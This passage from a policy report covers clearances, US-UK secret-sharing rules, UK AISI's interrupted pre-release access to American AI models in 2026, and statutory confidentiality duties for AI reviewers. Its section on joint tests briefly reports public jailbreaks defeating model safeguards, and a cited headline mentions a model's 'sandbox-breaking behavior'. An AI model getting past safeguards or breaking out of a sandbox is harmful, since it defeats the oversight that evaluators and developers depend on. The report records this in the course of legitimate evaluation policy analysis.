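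Even when the British government has given an assurance that an expert is cleared, the US agency responsible for the information must decide that sharing it serves American interests before she can read it. The United States then releases the information to the British government, not to her personally. For a limited access authorisation, by contrast, the US government does its own investigation.

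The state that created a secret keeps control of it after sharing it. If an American agency gave UK AISI a set of Secret test questions, the institute would need American consent to pass them to the EU or publish a finding that revealed them. CAISI would likewise need British consent to publish a joint finding that revealed British intelligence, because US rules presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security.

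Markings on a document can bar people from seeing it, whatever clearance they hold. American officials mark material NOFORN when no foreign citizen may see it, and the British equivalent is "UK Eyes Only". Other American markings list the countries that may receive the material. UK AISI hires people of many nationalities. An Australian on its staff would normally not be allowed to see questions released only to the UK, even if she had passed the same vetting as her British colleagues.

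The system for recognizing clearances between the US, the UK and their allies is designed for officials and contractors doing government work. An evaluator at a British company such as Apollo Research would need a government department to sponsor her and send the other government an assurance of her clearance.

### Five Eyes, NATO and AUKUS

The Five Eyes partnership, NATO and AUKUS all involve sharing secrets or sensitive technology, but none of them creates a common clearance.

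| Arrangement | What the members share | Whose vetting counts | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes (US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand) | Intelligence, above all intercepted communications, under an agreement that began between the US and the UK in 1946 | Each country's own, backed by decades of trust and exchanged staff | Access to material marked for one country only |
| NATO | Information belonging to the alliance, under common security rules | Each member clears its own citizens up to a NATO level | Access to another member's national secrets |
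| AUKUS (Australia, UK, US) | Submarine technology and other advanced military technology, including AI | Each country's own | Automatic acceptance of clearances; its main legal change was to remove many defence export licences between approved users |

Of Five Eyes, NATO and AUKUS, Five Eyes is the most useful for an AI test built on intelligence about a weapons programme, because agencies already mark much of that material for release to all five countries. NATO has more members, but a NATO Secret clearance does not entitle an official to see a test that the NSA wrote for its own use. AUKUS could make it easier to send defence equipment to an approved British laboratory, but it did not protect British users in June 2026, when US export controls cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

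### A British evaluator at CAISI

A UK AISI evaluator with Developed Vetting is about to spend a month at CAISI testing an unreleased American model. Some of the questions are classified. She is a British citizen, and her institute supports the visit.

| Approval | Who can refuse | What it protects | Does her vetting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place on the test team | UK AISI or CAISI | Mostly nothing secret; it is a staffing decision | Only if the post requires it |
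| Use of the model and the developer's files | The developer | Company secrets | Only if the developer asks for it |
| Acceptance of the British assurance | The US host | State secrets | Yes |
| Release of the classified questions to the UK | The agency that wrote them | State secrets | It is necessary but not sufficient |
| Compartmented intelligence or nuclear weapons information | The intelligence agency concerned or the Energy Department | State secrets | Partly; she needs further approval |
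| Export permission, if controls cover the model | The US government | American technology, including company secrets | Not by itself |
| Publication of the findings | The developer and both governments | Both kinds of secret | No |

Her vetting matters most in the third and fourth rows, where it makes approval possible but does not guarantee it. Nuclear information has its own route because the United States and the UK have shared some weapons information under a separate agreement since 1958.

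If the agency marked its questions NOFORN, she could run only the unclassified questions. Her American colleagues would run the rest, and she would learn the outcome only if the agency released it. If the test used no classified material, three of the seven approvals would no longer be needed, and the developer's consent would matter most.

The table has no row for a White House request to the developer, because no agreement between the two countries provides for one. CAISI could also refuse for political reasons, because it now reports informally to the White House.

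### Joint tests since 2024

On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. That autumn the institutes went beyond publicly accessible models and tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

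The US and UK AI institutes tested Claude and o1 on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards the US institute tested. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The challenges were public, so nobody needed a clearance to check them, and the institutes published their results. In 2025 both institutes also attacked safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and reported weaknesses that the companies then worked to fix.

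The 2024 agreement did not oblige any company to take part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI still has no legal power to make developers share models. Giving it that power would take legislation.

### The September 2026 restrictions

In June, the US government imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered all foreign citizens, including those who worked for American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. The European Commission responded that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. When the government first relaxed the controls, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to US organisations that operate and defend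 critical infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

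Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said "because they're American companies" and described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg.

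Anthropic never publicly said why it left the institute out. In its announcement, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests official involvement. British officials suspected an American request but could not confirm it in early September, and no public account gives the date of a White House request. It is also unclear whether UK AISI got early access to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. ITPro asked both companies but had no reply when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

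According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and would again let American developers share models with UK AISI before release, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

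Later events support the Telegraph's account. UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model took just over five hours to break into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure.

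Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The disruption lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

### Vetting or political permission

UK AISI's access to American models seems to have depended on political permission. It tested one company's strongest model but, within days, did not get to test another's, and nothing suggests that its staff had become less trustworthy in between. The June controls had already separated people by citizenship, regardless of vetting. Access reportedly returned because a minister lobbied for it, and the reports did not mention new security checks.

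Before June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its programme for giving vetted organisations its most capable hacking models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. But Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to vetted American users, so foreigners could not use it even if Anthropic had vetted them.

There is a reasonable security argument for the US position. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and whoever has it first can repair or exploit them. A government might want access before even an ally it trusts completely, and better vetting of the ally's staff would not change that. The official's claim of a consistent policy could also be true, since US agencies may have finished with Astra before the British began.

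If a US review used the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and UK AISI then spent five weeks on its deepest tests, the developer would have to wait 65 days or release the model before UK AISI had finished. Testing in parallel would take about 35 days. A short head start for the US, agreed in advance, would protect American systems with fewer drawbacks than a request that British officials learned about from rumours.

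The reported request would have applied to UK AISI's staff even if all of them had held Developed Vetting in September. Clearances would still have mattered if the two governments had wanted to share a classified benchmark.

### The EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Partners outside the Five Eyes can receive US classified information, but usually under narrower terms. The United States has had an agreement with the EU on classified information since 2007. US agreements with South Korea (1987) and Japan (2007) cover military information, so they may not apply to a test written by a civilian agency such as CAISI. The EU relies on member states to vet its officials for high clearances.

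A Japanese law that took effect in May 2025 made it easier to clear people outside government. It lets the state vet company employees who need sensitive information about economic security, such as weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An engineer at a Japanese AI company could now hold a clearance, but an American agency would still have to agree to share any information with her.

Singapore belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO, yet its AI safety institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with the American and British institutes in November 2024. Anyone could download the model's weights, so no developer had to grant access and no government had to share secrets. Later rounds included Japan, South Korea, the EU and others, and tested models in several languages and as agents. Open models make this kind of cooperation easy, but testing them does not cover the unreleased models that worry governments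 most.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which the UK cannot do. This power applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer that limits a model to its home country, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1, can largely avoid it.

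## Legal confidentiality duties as an alternative to clearances

A law can give named reviewers access to a company's secrets without a national security investigation, and punish them for disclosing what they see. It can also cover unclassified files that clearances do not reach, such as risk reports and incident records. Bank examiners, chemical weapons inspectors and people who handle the security plans of US nuclear plants already work under rules like these.

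Recent AI laws copy part of this model. They require reviewers to meet standards of skill and independence, and some give reviewers a right to see unredacted files. But the American laws mostly let the developer set the confidentiality terms, so a reviewer who leaked would face much the same consequences as under a private contract.

### Bank examiners, skilled persons and weapons inspectors

| System | Who may see the secrets | Check beforehand | Maximum penalty for disclosure | What may be published |
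|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees who need them for their work | Whatever the job requires | One year in prison, and dismissal | Whatever another law authorises |
| US bank examination | Examiners, the bank's own managers and some of its advisers | Background investigation for a position of trust; limits on loans and later jobs | As above; longer if prosecutors charge theft of government property | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or examination reports |
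| UK skilled persons | An outside firm that the regulator appoints or approves | Expertise, resources and conflicts of interest | Two years in prison | Usually a summary or nothing |
| US safeguards information | Anyone who needs it and passes the checks | FBI criminal history check, references, work and education history | Two years in prison; 20 if the person meant to harm the country | Documents with the protected details removed |
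| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors employed by the convention's own organisation | Each member state can reject an inspector | Dismissal; prosecution only if the organisation waives immunity | General information; more if the inspected state agrees |

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, bars federal employees from disclosing, without legal authorization, a company's trade secrets, methods or finances that they learn through their work. A CAISI tester who passed on a developer's safeguard design could go to prison for a year. A temporary government appointment should bring an outside expert under the same law, but METR's staff are not covered when they read Anthropic's files under contract. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their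 files.

Bank regulation adds rules about examiners' own interests. With narrow exceptions, examiners may not borrow from banks they examine, and senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. Examination reports belong to the regulator, and the bank needs permission to share them with most outsiders. If an AI law copied this rule, a developer might be unable to show an outside evaluator such as METR what government examiners had found.

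These duties have not stopped every leak. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential New York Fed documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague still working there. Both men pleaded guilty and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. An AI law could likewise fine companies that use leaked secrets, which might deter rivals more than a short prison term deters an individual.

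Secrecy can also hide warnings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, but its depositors learned of them only after the collapse.

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, UK financial regulators can require a report on a firm by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The firm under review pays for the report. Anyone who receives confidential information from the regulator commits an offence by disclosing it without consent, unless an exception applies. The confidentiality of files that come straight from the firm depends more on the firm's contract with the skilled person.

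A legal duty of confidentiality can keep a critical report from the public. A skilled person's report criticised how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority published only a summary, but Parliament's Treasury Committee released the full text in February 2018.

Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants in many countries. They sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave the job. Each state receives the names of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. An inspected site can cover equipment or put away papers unrelated to the inspection, but it must still show that it complies. An AI law could copy these rules for on-site reviews, but developers could use the power to reject reviewers to exclude their most capable critics.

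### Safeguards information at nuclear plants

Safeguards information is the closest precedent for AI safety evidence because private companies create and keep it. Congress established the category in 1980. It covers unclassified details, such as guard deployments and alarm layouts, of how licensed companies protect nuclear material and a plant's vital equipment. The rules for it are separate from those on Restricted Data.

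The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can protect a detail only if its release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. The law also tells the NRC to apply the minimum restrictions needed. To see the information, a person normally has to meet three conditions:

1. **Need to know.** Someone responsible for protecting the information decides that she needs it for her job or contract.
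2. **Criminal history check.** She gives her fingerprints, and the FBI returns any criminal record it finds.
3. **Trustworthiness.** An official checks her employment, education and personal references and decides whether she is "trustworthy and reliable".

A company's background check on an outside expert does not require citizenship, a sponsoring agency or an investigation of her relatives abroad. The company may not reject her solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal, or use her record to discriminate by national origin. She can also correct mistakes in the record before the company makes a final decision.

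The FBI's files mostly cover arrests in the United States, so this check would show little about a researcher who moved from London last year. A foreign agent could also have a clean record. However, the studies of past spies suggest that a full clearance investigation misses many offenders too.

When a community group challenges a nuclear plant's licence, its expert may also see the safeguards information she needs to argue a specific objection. To establish a need to know, she must have the knowledge or training to use the information effectively. If the two sides disagree about access, the official presiding over the case can order disclosure and set protective terms. A clearance system has no equivalent test of expertise and no hearing at which a critic can demand information.

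The duty binds anyone who obtains the information, whether or not they work for a nuclear company. A wilful breach can lead to prosecution, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also seek civil fines of more than $300,000 per violation. Holders must lock up documents that are not in use and keep files on computers that unauthorised people cannot reach through a network.

Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI. A researcher who tests models for hacking skills would supply fingerprints, references and a work history. There is no published average time for safeguards checks, but a decision based on these records should take weeks instead of months.

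The pool of reviewers could also be larger. The earlier rough estimate started with 1,000 experts and ended with 63 cleared reviewers. If citizenship no longer mattered and the lighter check raised the share willing to take part from 40% to a guessed 60%, the same calculation would give 135 reviewers (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.9).

Congress would have to change two parts of the nuclear model. Nuclear companies usually decide whether an applicant is trustworthy, but an AI developer should not have that power over its own reviewers, so a regulator would need to decide. The category of protected information would also have to be narrow, because AI developers publish test results and descriptions of their safeguards, and a broad law could make that a crime. Working jailbreaks and plans for guarding model weights fit the nuclear definition well, but most records of how staff responded to an incident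 do not.

### Experts under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, places a confidentiality duty on outside experts. It binds the European Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and respect public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

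Article 68 of the EU AI Act creates a scientific panel that advises the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission chooses members for their current expertise and their independence from AI providers, and their declarations of interests are public. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models and can request access to the models, including their source code. These experts must be panel members or meet the same criteria. Neither article requires a background investigation.

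The Act does use clearances to protect a state's own files. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises. Only staff of the supervising authority who hold the right clearance may read them.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not set a prison term for an expert who leaks. EU law separately imposes a duty of professional secrecy on officials and committee members, but the punishment would depend largely on the expert's terms of appointment and on national law, so the same leak could have different consequences in France and Ireland.

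The article also exempts disclosures that the EU's trade secrets directive protects, including those that reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. A reviewer who told the press that a developer had hidden a serious incident might have a defence under this exemption. An American who disclosed classified information to the press would have no comparable public interest defence.

### Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York

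In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result.

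Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the law, and other material they reasonably need. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to read files on its premises and impose confidentiality obligations. These are private terms, like those in the agreements evaluators already sign, but the developer can no longer refuse to be audited.

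The state may learn less than the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the redacted version to state officials. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A bank regulator, by contrast, can read everything its examiners write.

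The Illinois report must also list the people who carried out the audit. Foreign recruiters could use a published list to find targets, so the developer and auditor should consider removing the names from the public version.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether these organisations have staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and are free from control by the companies they assess.

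SB 813 does not require vetting of individual reviewers or create a duty to keep a developer's secrets. The nearest provision requires the agency to consider "lapses in cybersecurity", among other factors, when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. Developers are not required to hire these organisations.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register before they carry out certain AI audits, starting on 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions. An earlier version barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the summary of the enacted version does not list that ban. According to the summaries, auditors may not seek or accept work with the company during an audit, whereas the earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after finishing. The agency can remove a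 registered auditor who breaks the law and refer the case to the attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, does not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator. That department already handles confidential bank examinations, so New York could adapt the bank examiner model if lawmakers later gave the office power to inspect AI developers.

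### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of review:

- **Annual audits** for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Auditors need "demonstrated competence" and may have no financial interest in the developer.
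- **Continuing assessment** for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the organisations that do this work.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and describe its staff's technical qualifications. The bill does not require background checks, clearances or US citizenship, although the Under Secretary could probably add some vetting by regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill and predicts that licensing will attract former AI company engineers and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. Some of these people could not get a US clearance.

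Developers could impose confidentiality terms on both kinds of reviewer. For licensed organisations, the terms would have to be "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information", and the reviewers would have to report any important limit on their access. These rules would be stronger than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, because a developer that withheld necessary files could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

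A reviewer who leaked would face no specific penalty under the bill, although her organisation might lose its licence. Existing trade secret law would still apply, but it may not cover someone who publishes a file on principle. Congress could close this gap by creating an offence modelled on the Trade Secrets Act.

Licensed organisations would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The public would get a redacted copy. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was excessive, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The bill does not give reviewers the right METR has to dispute redactions publicly.

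The bill is still pending, and Trahan is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. As introduced, the bill would have blocked new state obligations on frontier audits, which could have displaced the Illinois law. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not published new bill text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

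### Clearances, statutes and contracts compared

| | US clearance | Statutory duty | Private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | On average 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret for contractors | Probably weeks with a check like the one for safeguards information, once the system exists | Depends on negotiation; sometimes under three months |
| Foreign nationals | Not eligible, apart from rare limited authorisations | Eligible unless the statute excludes them | Eligible unless the developer or export controls exclude them |
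| Penalty for a leak | Up to ten years in prison per offence under the Espionage Act | One or two years in most of the existing systems | Lawsuit and loss of access; prison only if the leak is also a crime |
| Access to classified material | Yes, with need to know | No | No |
| Right to publish | Not classified material; some drafts need government review | Depends on the statute; regulators often publish little | Depends on the terms; METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions publicly |
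| Who can withdraw access | The sponsor, another agency or the president, with little court review | The regulator, usually with court review | The developer |

A review could combine these arrangements. A statute could guarantee access to a developer's files, a contract could set the rules for a particular visit, and one or two team members could hold clearances for a classified test.

### Objections to a statutory duty

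A year in prison is unlikely to deter an agent of a foreign intelligence service, which can offer money and a home beyond the reach of American courts. But anyone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government already risks up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act, with or without a clearance or contract. The clearance process also includes a search of counterintelligence files, which the FBI fingerprint check does not. Congress could let a regulator request that search for AI reviewers without adopting the citizenship rule or the rest of the clearance process.

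A confidentiality statute cannot give reviewers access to classified threat information. This is the strongest reason to give some of them clearances, particularly for tests of weapons knowledge or hacking. Agencies can reduce the need for clearances by preparing versions of the information that can be shared, as the NNSA did for Anthropic.

Regulators may also become too close to the companies they oversee. The FRONTIER Act would give licensing power to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports. An administration could use that power against a critical reviewer, much as it can revoke a clearance. However, the reviewer could normally challenge a licensing decision in court as arbitrary, while courts rarely examine the reasons for a clearance decision. She would be better protected if the law required her report to go to Congress as well and allowed her to publish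 unclassified findings.

A criminal penalty could also silence a reviewer who finds that a developer has misled the public. US law already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Lawmakers would need to decide whether this protection is enough when officials ignore the report. The EU's public interest exception goes further but gives companies less certainty that their secrets will stay secret.

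National laws are also hard to enforce abroad. A British reviewer who read files in San Francisco and leaked them in London might face prosecution in the United States, but American officials would have to extradite her. Congress could not make her disclosure a crime under British law, and Parliament has not created an equivalent of section 166 for AI. The EU AI Act lets authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate protection. Governments could go further and agree to prosecute leaks of company secrets from each other's countries. Until they do, a contract with the reviewer's employer may be easier to enforce than a foreign criminal law.
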